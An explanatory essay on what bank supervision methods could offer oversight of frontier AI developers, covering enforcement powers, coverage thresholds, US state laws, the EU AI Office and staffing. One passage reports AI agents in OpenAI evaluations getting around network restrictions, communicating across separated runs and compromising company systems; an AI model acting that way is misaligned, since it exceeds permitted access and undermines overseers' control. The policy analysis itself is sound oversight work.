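# What Bank Supervision Methods Could and Could Not Offer Frontier AI Oversight

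## How bank supervision works and why it is proposed for AI

Prudential supervision is the continuing official oversight of whether financial firms operate safely. A bank's supervisors read records that outsiders never see, question its staff, grade its management and press the bank to change its practices, sometimes when it has broken no rule. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government joined them after 1863. Since 2025, a few legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed similar supervision for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, cited bank supervision as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

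### How a bank fails

Suppose a bank holds 100 million dollars in loans and bonds, funded by 92 million from depositors and 8 million from its owners. The owners' 8 million is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. If borrowers default on 5 million, the owners bear the whole loss. If borrowers default on 10 million, the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns, and somebody other than the owners has to bear the last 2 million of the loss.

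A bank also needs liquidity, which is the ability to come up with cash when people ask for it. Depositors can usually withdraw their money at once, but borrowers repay mortgages over decades. If depositors want 30 million this week and the bank has 10 million in cash, it has to sell loans or bonds quickly, probably for less than they would otherwise fetch, and the loss on each sale reduces its capital. A bank that looked solvent can become insolvent within days this way, even if no more borrowers default.

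Trouble at one bank rarely stays there. Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* describes three ways it spreads. A bank that cannot repay its debts may cause the firms that lent to it to fail. Investors may pull their money out of any bank that resembles the failed one, which is how the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 helped bring down Signature and First Republic. And a bank that sells assets at fire-sale prices lowers their value for every other firm that holds them and must record them at the market price. If enough banks weaken together, even sound businesses and households cannot borrow, and a recession gets deeper or longer.

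A bank's owners have little reason to consider these costs, because most of them fall on other people. Deposit insurance also removes most of depositors' reason to monitor the bank. Economists call the resulting temptation to take risks at someone else's expense moral hazard. Governments could remove nearly all the danger by allowing banks to hold only government debt, but then banks would make no loans. So governments accept some bank failures. Tarullo notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make the banks.

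### Rules, and the people who look behind them

Regulation means published, binding rules that apply to all firms of a kind. The ideal banking rule would be something like "no bank may run more than a 1 percent risk of failure", but nobody could enforce it. Tarullo points out that an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but no instrument measures a bank's risk of failing. Regulators therefore use things they can observe. The most important is the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets after the regulator has multiplied each one by a number representing its riskiness.

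Tarullo's example of this problem is credit lines, which are promises to lend a customer up to a set amount on request. The first international capital rules gave a line of more than one year a weight of 50 percent and a line of up to one year a weight of zero. Under the 8 percent minimum ratio of the time, a bank that promised 100 million dollars for thirteen months needed about 4 million in capital, while a bank that promised the same sum for 364 days needed none. Banks therefore wrote many lines of just under a year. This complied with the rule, but the zero weight was presumably based on experience with short lines of every length, and the lines were now concentrated at the longer, riskier end of that range.

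Two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw this happening, though the public could not, and reported it. Regulators later imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper, with an informal assurance that the bank will honour them. Banks do not formally report such lines to regulators, so someone with access to the bank has to find them.

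Regulators set the risk weight, and supervisors notice when it no longer works as its drafters intended. In Tarullo's account, the rules already reflect society's choice between more lending and fewer crises, and supervisors protect that choice from banks that undermine it, deliberately or not. He argues that supervisors should not use their position to raise the requirements by stealth. But his account describes a system with half a dozen volumes of federal rules. In the 1960s there were few such rules, and supervisors in effect made society's choice themselves, one bank at a time.

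Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. Working alongside these agencies, state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank shares the work with national authorities. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has members from 28 jurisdictions according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), sets common standards. National authorities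 put those standards into effect, and the committee itself does not supervise banks.

Four of the supervisors' methods matter most for the comparison with AI:

- An examination is a structured inspection of a bank's records, staff and controls. It ends in findings and a rating, which in the United States runs from 1 (best) to 5.
- Confidential supervisory information is whatever supervisors obtain or write in the course of their work, and a bank may not disclose it without permission. Secrecy encourages candour. It also means that the public usually gets a look at supervision only after a bank has failed.
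- A stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession. If the result is poor, the regulator usually makes the bank build up capital by paying less to shareholders, as the law professor Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, explains in a paper for Microsoft on what AI testers might learn from the practice.
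- A living will is a bank's own advance plan for how it could fail without a public rescue or wider damage.

### What an AI supervisor would be guarding against

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so which systems qualify changes as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) links the term to dangerous capabilities and lists three difficulties for a regulator: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and it is hard to stop a model's capabilities from spreading.

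Bank supervisors oversee whole banks, not individual loans. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour the same approach for AI, with laws that cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

The risks an AI developer faces are different from the risks it poses to others. Thieves might steal its models, customers might sue it, or it might run out of money. Other people might suffer because a criminal used its model to attack a hospital's computers or to make a weapon, or because a model acted in ways its developer did not intend and could not stop. In banking, harm to the public mostly follows from trouble at the bank, so a supervisor who keeps the bank sound also protects the public. An AI developer's model can do serious harm even while the company is profitable and well funded.

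AI systems have already harmed outsiders on a small scale while their developer carried on in business. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI's financial accounts would not have alerted a supervisor to any of this. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the others that announced serious containment failures that summer. These incidents are not much evidence about how large the harm could get.

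The remedies used in banking do not transfer neatly to AI either. Capital works because a bank's losses are financial and its owners' money can cover them. An AI company's financial reserves could not undo a pandemic. Pranav Mehta (2026) adds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a central bank can supply cash during a financial panic, but that no comparable tool exists once a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, has spread. AI oversight therefore depends more on catching problems beforehand.

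### Who makes the comparison

Peter Wills makes the most developed legal argument for supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Wills defines supervision as public servants having both the power to gather information that a company would not otherwise give them and discretion over how to respond to it. They might read internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. If they found something worrying, they could offer informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement.

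Wills thinks supervision suits AI because the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules and the worst risks are still speculative. Officials could build expertise and watch for warning signs while holding off on rigid requirements. They would also learn about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, which often begins before the public knows the model exists.

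*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's case, sets a test of necessity for supervising an industry. It allows supervision only if no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could in fact achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI passes this test.

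The argument that supervision lacks good alternatives is fairly strong. Detailed rules quickly go out of date. Broad principles last longer, but someone must decide whether a given company satisfies a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". That takes inside information and judgement, which is most of what Wills means by supervision. Wills concedes that supervisors with this discretion may act arbitrarily, defer to the industry, leave companies unsure how to comply, obstruct useful products and become a target for hackers. Whether the objective outweighs these dangers depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, so someone who considers severe harm from AI very unlikely could reasonably reject supervision.

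The hardest part of the test is whether supervision could do the job, and the banking record gives mixed support. Tarullo thinks supervision is necessary but concludes that it is prone to periodic, significant failures, even under leaders who believe in it. Bank supervisors also have an extensive body of rules to protect, whereas an AI supervisor would start out closer to the bank examiner of the 1960s, deciding case by case how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits. Wills counts that flexibility as an advantage, but it would leave a great deal of discretion to officials whose work is mostly secret.

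Wills's test doesn't specify how closely the officials should watch companies. A more demanding proposal would give each company a dedicated team of supervisors that follows it all year and gets to know its technology, managers and habits. Regulators already supervise finance and nuclear power this way, and the case for doing the same with AI rests on what the three industries have in common.

Large banks and AI developers are both complex. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, because nobody can understand an institution of that size through occasional visits. AI developers are large companies too, and they build systems that they themselves understand poorly. A company can also learn to satisfy a fixed reporting form while ignoring its purpose, but this is harder when a supervisor may ask for anything.

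How quickly risks change also matters. Officials can test some products thoroughly before sale and check the factory occasionally afterwards, as long as the product stays the same. But a bank's risks can change completely between two scheduled inspections. At an AI developer, the most serious risks may arise before release, when the company uses its newest model for AI research, so an inspection timed to the release would come too late.

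Teams like these are expensive, so they make sense only if an accident would be extremely damaging and there are few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, eight banking groups under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision, and three to six companies at the frontier of AI.

That last figure is the weakest support for the proposal, since older capabilities get cheaper to reproduce every year. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. It is also risky to infer that finance and nuclear power should have dedicated supervisors from the fact that they do, because frightening accidents create political demand for inspectors whether or not inspectors are the best remedy. Both industries have widely accepted measures of risk, which AI lacks.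 Supporters reply that the lack of such measures makes judgement more necessary, which is true, but it also makes good judgement harder to tell from bad.

Mehta focuses more on the sector than on individual companies. Mehta proposes adapting the Basel Committee's capital buffers into safety requirements that would tighten when capabilities surge across several developers at once.

A rival model, also from finance, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees its members, US brokerage firms, and is itself overseen by a government agency. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared organisation to test advanced models before deployment. Claims Journal's *US Considers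 Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering a watchdog of this type. Such a body could draw on the industry's expertise, but its members would be the companies it was meant to restrain.

Amodei's plan copies the form of bank supervision most directly. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies for long periods, with access close to that of an internal risk team and the right to publish their findings, subject to limited redactions. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objects that the plan omits enforcement powers, which she sees as the important part. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill's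 comments reached Chinese readers through 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a summary of a CNBC story.

Rosenbacke and colleagues agree, and add that the plan lacks independent pay and escalating responses. Their point about pay needs qualifying, because banks do fund many of their supervisors. But the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think an AI scheme has to wait for a statute, though. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread and published what it found. It had no public authority, but it could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination.

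## Deciding which companies to supervise and with what powers

The New York clearing house could examine its members because they wanted to stay members. Government supervisors likewise rely on controlling things that banks need. An American bank needs a charter, which is government permission to operate, and deposit insurance, since few people would keep their savings in a bank without it. It also wants access to the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks that are short of cash. Officials can withhold any of these, so a bank has good reason to listen to an examiner even if the examiner can't cite a specific law.

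### Why closing a bank was a weak threat

The main power of the first federal bank supervisors was to close a bank that broke the law. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, a national bank could issue its own banknotes if it deposited government bonds with the Treasury to back them. If the bank broke this or another requirement of the Act, the Comptroller of the Currency could put it into receivership, which meant taking it from its owners and closing it. As Tarullo explains, this was a severe response to what might be a modest breach, and it often reduced the credit available to a growing economy. The Comptroller therefore let some violations pass.

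Examiners had even less power over risky lending that broke no law. They could tell a bank to stop, but if it refused, the Comptroller could do nothing but close it, and could do that only if it had also violated the Act. The newer agencies began with similarly blunt tools. The Federal Reserve could refuse to lend to a bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could end its insurance, which would soon have forced the bank to close.

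Congress later added milder penalties. In 1966 it allowed the agencies to issue cease-and-desist orders, which legally require a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and to remove bank officials for lawbreaking or certain unsafe conduct. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added fines. After the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, it required supervisors to take certain measures as a bank's capital falls through set categories, and let them choose whether to take others.

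Suppose fixing a weakness in its lending would cost a bank $3 million, and closure would cost its owners $200 million. If the owners think there is a 1 percent chance that the supervisor will close the bank over this weakness, their expected loss is $2 million, and they leave the weakness alone. If they think there is an 80 percent chance of a $5 million fine, their expected loss is $4 million, and they fix it. The smaller penalty works better because the owners expect the supervisor to use it. But the supervisor has to impose a harsher penalty if the bank pays the fine without fixing the weakness, or a rich bank will treat fines as a cost of doing business.

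Supervisors also have leverage when a bank needs approval for something, such as a merger, which an agency can refuse because it doubts the quality of the bank's management. Mergers are often urgent, and Tarullo observes that banks may work much more diligently on supervisors' complaints around the time of an application. A poor examination rating also raises a bank's deposit insurance premium.

None of this helps if supervisors are slow to act. When Silicon Valley Bank's own models gave unfavourable results for its liquidity and exposure to interest rates, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices. Its supervisors had the full range of penalties available but did not act quickly or forcefully.

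### What an AI company could lose

AI developers do not need a charter to train a model. Wills would create a similar requirement by having legislators ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could delay launches, require changes and, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on this work, Wills would also let supervisors undo a deployment.

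Revoking an AI developer's licence would have much the same weakness as closing a bank in 1863. If hospitals, businesses and government agencies depended on the developer's models, shutting it down would hurt them, so officials would hesitate to do it. A ban on further training would not remove existing models. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

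So an AI supervisor would also need powers milder than revocation. It might require an outside test before release, forbid the company from using a new model for unsupervised research, or delay a launch until the company fixed a particular fault. These powers would be easier to use, and most would apply before the public came to depend on the model.

Registration is a less demanding starting point. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) includes registration of frontier models among the legal structures that governments should build so that they can make and apply rules later. Officials can use a register to find out whom to contact, and once companies need to be registered, officials can withhold registration. But if registering only requires filling in a form, a company can register without changing anything else it does.

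Membership of an industry body could serve the same purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) criticises the idea of an AI version of FINRA, but quotes a supporter's description of how it would work. Membership would be mandatory, the industry would pay, and the body's rules would have the force of law. A government agency could direct or veto the body's actions, and members could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. The state would compel membership, because companies could escape a voluntary body's rules by leaving.

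A government could also offer developers a benefit in return for accepting oversight, as it does for banks with deposit insurance. It could protect developers overseen by an approved body from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that feared being sued might well accept, but one that expected to win in court would have little reason to, and it might be the developer most in need of supervision.

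### Companies or models

A law has to define which companies it covers. Many proposals, including Wills's example, do this by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a common threshold is 10^26. This measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. These models also do better when given more computing power during use, which a training threshold doesn't include.

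Lawyers would also have to decide what counts as training. Should the total include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count? If a developer uses a covered model to invent a cheaper training method, does the law also cover the cheaper model? Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but states might answer them differently, and companies could design their training to stay just below the threshold.

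Covering only models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks also come from the company rather than from any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose to cover whole companies. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. Like the supporters of dedicated supervisory teams, they point out that AI services, like bank products but unlike most pills, can become riskier after they go on sale.

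A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for cheap but dangerous models from smaller developers.

I would not expect any single number to work for every company, and real developers show why.

 

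OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta meet the usual thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. It would not have met a revenue threshold then, but it would have met one for research spending once its budget grew large enough.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is harder to bring under supervision. Its published figures for V3, released in December 2024, imply about 3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. It then built R1 from V3, and R1 rivalled o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also published the weights of both models, so people abroad could run them without dealing with the company.

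Officials can stop a foreign bank from opening a branch in New York by refusing it a licence, but a foreign AI developer can publish its model weights without opening an office anywhere. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests that a country's laws, if well designed, can still influence companies abroad, partly by giving them good practices to copy. This seems most likely to work on developers that want customers in that country, and least likely on those that give their models away.

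### Tiers, and companies that outgrow them

The most important global banks face stricter requirements than other banks. The Basel Committee identifies them by their size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other institutions and how hard they would be to replace. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that AI supervision might also need tiers if the number of frontier developers grows.

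Silicon Valley Bank shows how tiers can go wrong. It quadrupled in size within a few years, and Tarullo describes how several important rules applied to it late or not at all. All but the largest banks could leave certain losses on their bonds out of their regulatory capital until they sold the bonds. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital therefore looked comfortable while rising interest rates were making it insolvent at market prices. A standard test of whether a bank has enough cash for thirty days didn't apply to it until December 2022, about three months before it failed.

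AI companies can grow faster than that, so a supervisor would need the power to move a company up a tier without waiting for its annual accounts. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

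### What the law now allows

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) for California and New York, and on a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, for Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
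| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

Under California law, the state receives information from large AI developers but has little right to seek more. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering the risks it tests for and the safeguards it applies. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law doesn't give the office a bank examiner's power to inspect the company or order changes. An earlier draft of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that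 requirement.

New York comes closer to bank supervision, at least on paper. Its law places a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. A large developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, so the law already has two tiers.

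The filing requirement resembles a charter, but the statement companies file mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office can require further information in it, which could become a useful power, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the office can also make rules. These powers give the office some discretion over what companies disclose, but they do not let it refuse a filing because a model seems dangerous.

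Large developers could easily afford New York's penalties. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), a developer that fails to file faces a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars a year, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company in the large tier. The same amendments cut the law's other maximum fines from 10 million and 30 million dollars to 1 million and 3 million. New York's office has the opposite problem from the Comptroller of 1863, whose penalty was too severe to use.

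New York can also fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including internal use and cybersecurity, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for most of them. A company that follows a weak framework may therefore be less likely to be fined than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework.

Illinois adds a requirement that large frontier developers have an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this applies from January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially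 complied with the law. The state receives a summary and a redacted report.

The audit gives Illinois better information than California or New York gets, because someone other than the company has checked it. But the state's right to information is limited, and it has almost no discretion to supervise. The company hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance, so a state official who wanted to pursue a strange result would have no examiner to send. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

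The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself and seek access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission therefore has both information rights and discretion, with several steps it can take between requesting information and withdrawing a model.

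It is less clear how the Commission will use these powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that the Commission plans to focus on whether companies that signed its code of practice are following it, and that it has told signatories to expect "increased trust". The Act also deals mainly with models that companies place on the European market, so its authority over a model that an American developer uses only internally is less certain.

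### Reaching AI suppliers through their bank customers

Bank supervisors already have some influence over AI companies, because banks buy their products. A bank remains responsible for work it outsources, so examiners can ask how the bank chose an AI model, what its contract allows it to inspect and what it would do if the service stopped. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets US agencies examine certain services that outside firms perform for banks.

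A 2023 law gives Britain a more direct route. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, can then set requirements for the supplier's services to financial firms, demand information and, in serious cases, restrict those services.

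If forty banks each review the same model, they will repeat much of the same work, and each might lack the bargaining power to get good answers. A 2026 British proposal for common model testing would reduce this repetition. Each bank would still have to check the model for its own use, since a model that summarises documents well may be bad at judging loan applications.

This route is useful for a narrow set of problems. Financial supervisors care whether an AI service will fail, leak customers' data or lead many banks into the same mistake. They have no particular mandate to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon, or what the developer does with a model it hasn't sold. A developer that earns little from banks could also give up those customers if the demands became too heavy.

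### Discretion and the rule of law

A company should be able to learn from published law what it has to do, and officials should treat similar companies alike. Supervision puts both principles at risk because supervisors make requests in private and may ask one firm for something they don't ask of another. Banking industry representatives argue that this conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make rules and decisions. The agencies answer that supervisory guidance isn't legally binding, but Tarullo acknowledges that they intend it to change what banks do and that it usually does.

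The objection may be stronger for AI than for banking. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a supervisor who delayed one company's release by two months could cause it to lose customers to a rival. Officials might have good reasons for the delay, but if they didn't, the company would find that hard to prove, especially if the evidence about its rival was confidential.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* answers with its test of necessity, which justifies discretion only where nothing else would work. Tarullo's account of banking provides another reply. A bank knows when a supervisor has gone too far and can complain to senior officials, a court or a friendly member of Congress, but the public usually can't tell when a supervisor has done too little. Tarullo also points out that agency leaders can use the same discretion to relax oversight quietly, without the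 public process required to change a rule. On this view, complaints about overreach get too much attention relative to neglect.

That reply shows that companies can defend themselves better than the public can, but not that officials will treat them fairly. A more practical answer is to separate the power to ask questions from the power to give orders. Supervisors can have wide freedom to ask, since a mistaken question takes up only some staff time. For orders, the law can require a stated standard, written reasons and an appeal, because a company can lose a product to a mistaken one. Banking does roughly this, since a bank can contest a cease-and-desist order at a hearing and then in court.

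A government that refuses to create a supervisor still has discretion over AI companies. *The Captured Exception*, an essay on American AI policy, argues that the federal government disavowed mandatory licensing of AI and then intervened in the affairs of a single company. One essay is weak evidence of a general pattern. But a government with no settled procedure may still act when it is alarmed, and the company would then have fewer protections than a supervised bank.

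Legislators could also define more narrowly what supervisors may object to. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to limit "unsafe or unsound" practices mostly to those likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances. This would make supervision more predictable, but supervisors might struggle to challenge something like the 364-day credit lines. A similar limit in AI law would be harder to write, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. If officials could act only on proven harm, they would often have to wait for it to happen.

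## Staffing the supervisor and keeping it independent

In 2014, the Federal Reserve's dedicated teams for the eight largest banks had 15 to 20 supervisors each, or 120 to 160 in total. They were a small part of its supervisory workforce, which Tarullo says grew from 2,448 people in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022, counting both the Board of Governors in Washington and the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The assets of the five largest banks grew faster, from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation.

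In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a staff cut of about 30 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reports that the cut applies only to the supervision division in Washington, which was to shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through retirements and voluntary departures. Those 150 posts are about 4 percent of the 3,700. Bowman's June 2026 memo completing the division's reorganisation did not mention job cuts, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*. In October the Federal Reserve was also regrouping supervision into five regions and planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026), *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

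The other two agencies are cutting more deeply. The FDIC planned to have 1,300 fewer employees in 2026, including nearly 330 examiners, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Workforce Cuts Won’t Detract From Agency Mission, Hill Says* (2025). Its inspector general found that the offices for supervising complex banks and handling failed ones had each lost about 20 percent of their staff, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) signalled that it would cut almost a third of its staff, and *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry* reports that some teams were losing more than two-thirds of theirs. The OCC offered another round of buyouts in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026).

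Bowman argues that bank oversight had become too complicated and imposed unnecessary costs. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, replied that the Federal Reserve had needed nearly a decade to build up its supervisory capacity (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). Rugaber and Sweet (2025) quote Barr's prediction that a smaller staff would respond more slowly and be less able to look ahead. It may take years to find out who is right, because a flaw that examiners miss in a bank's risk model usually does no visible damage until a recession or a market shock.

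### What five teams would cost

Teams of the same size for five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people. According to the Federal Reserve's budget report, the Board spent $616.2 million on salaries in 2024 for the equivalent of 3,176 full-time employees, or about $194,000 each. At that rate, the five teams would cost $15 million to $19 million a year in salaries, or $18 million to $24 million with pensions and other benefits. This is a rough estimate because the average covers economists, lawyers and support staff as well as supervisors.

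AI developers pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research and engineering jobs at base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares. If the supervisor paid $400,000 per employee, its salary bill would be $30 million to $40 million. Split among five companies, $40 million is $8 million each, or 1.6 percent of revenue for a developer just above New York's $500 million threshold. The industry could afford that. The limits on government pay are a harder problem. A government can't offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary, and most US federal employees can't be paid more than about $195,000. Congress exempted the bank agencies from the ordinary federal pay scale, and an AI supervisor would need the same exemption.

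The five teams would also need support from other staff. The Federal Reserve's supervision division spent $139.8 million in 2024, but the Board attributes $438 million to supervision and regulation as a whole, which includes work and shared costs elsewhere in the agency. Supervisors of the largest banks can ask economists, market specialists and financial stability researchers for help. An AI supervisor would want equivalent specialists, such as security engineers and people who can run large experiments on a model, and it would have to pay for computing power.

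Tarullo doubts that the Federal Reserve could extend its programme for the largest banks to the thousands of others, because there are not enough good supervisors. That objection mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI oversight, which would cover only five companies. The quality of supervisors would still be a problem. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank can detect hidden risks that the rules fail to contain. The FDIC had trouble filling its team at Signature Bank, and some of the people it found lacked the experience to keep up with a bank that was changing quickly.

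### The public institutes that exist now

Britain's AI Security Institute arguably comes closest to having the technical staff an AI supervisor would need. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical employees and an annual budget of about £66 million, and it advertised some jobs with salaries of up to £145,000. It tests models and studies safeguards, but it relies on companies for access and can't order them to change anything.

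The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a similar role and much less money. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That would pay about 50 people at the Federal Reserve Board's average salary, with nothing left for computers.

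The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but only some of them work on the most capable models, because the Office also promotes the use of AI in Europe and helps to apply the rest of the AI Act. It is the only one of the three bodies that can compel a developer to do anything, but it has fewer testers than the British body.

A tester measures what a model can do, while a supervisor also has to judge whether the company's managers would act on a bad result. Michael Hsu, a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, described bank supervision as a craft that needs fluency with numbers but also curiosity, an ability to spot nonsense and a tolerance for tough conversations. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that the US government recruit people who can imagine threats and forecast capabilities, as well as technical specialists.

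### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an overseer to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Career incentives can cause it, because an examiner who hopes for a better-paid job at a bank may avoid annoying its managers. It can also happen without any hope of a job, because an examiner who works with bankers every day and respects them may start to see problems the way they do. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In 2009, at the New York Fed's request, the Columbia finance professor David Beim reviewed its failures before the financial crisis. One employee described seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

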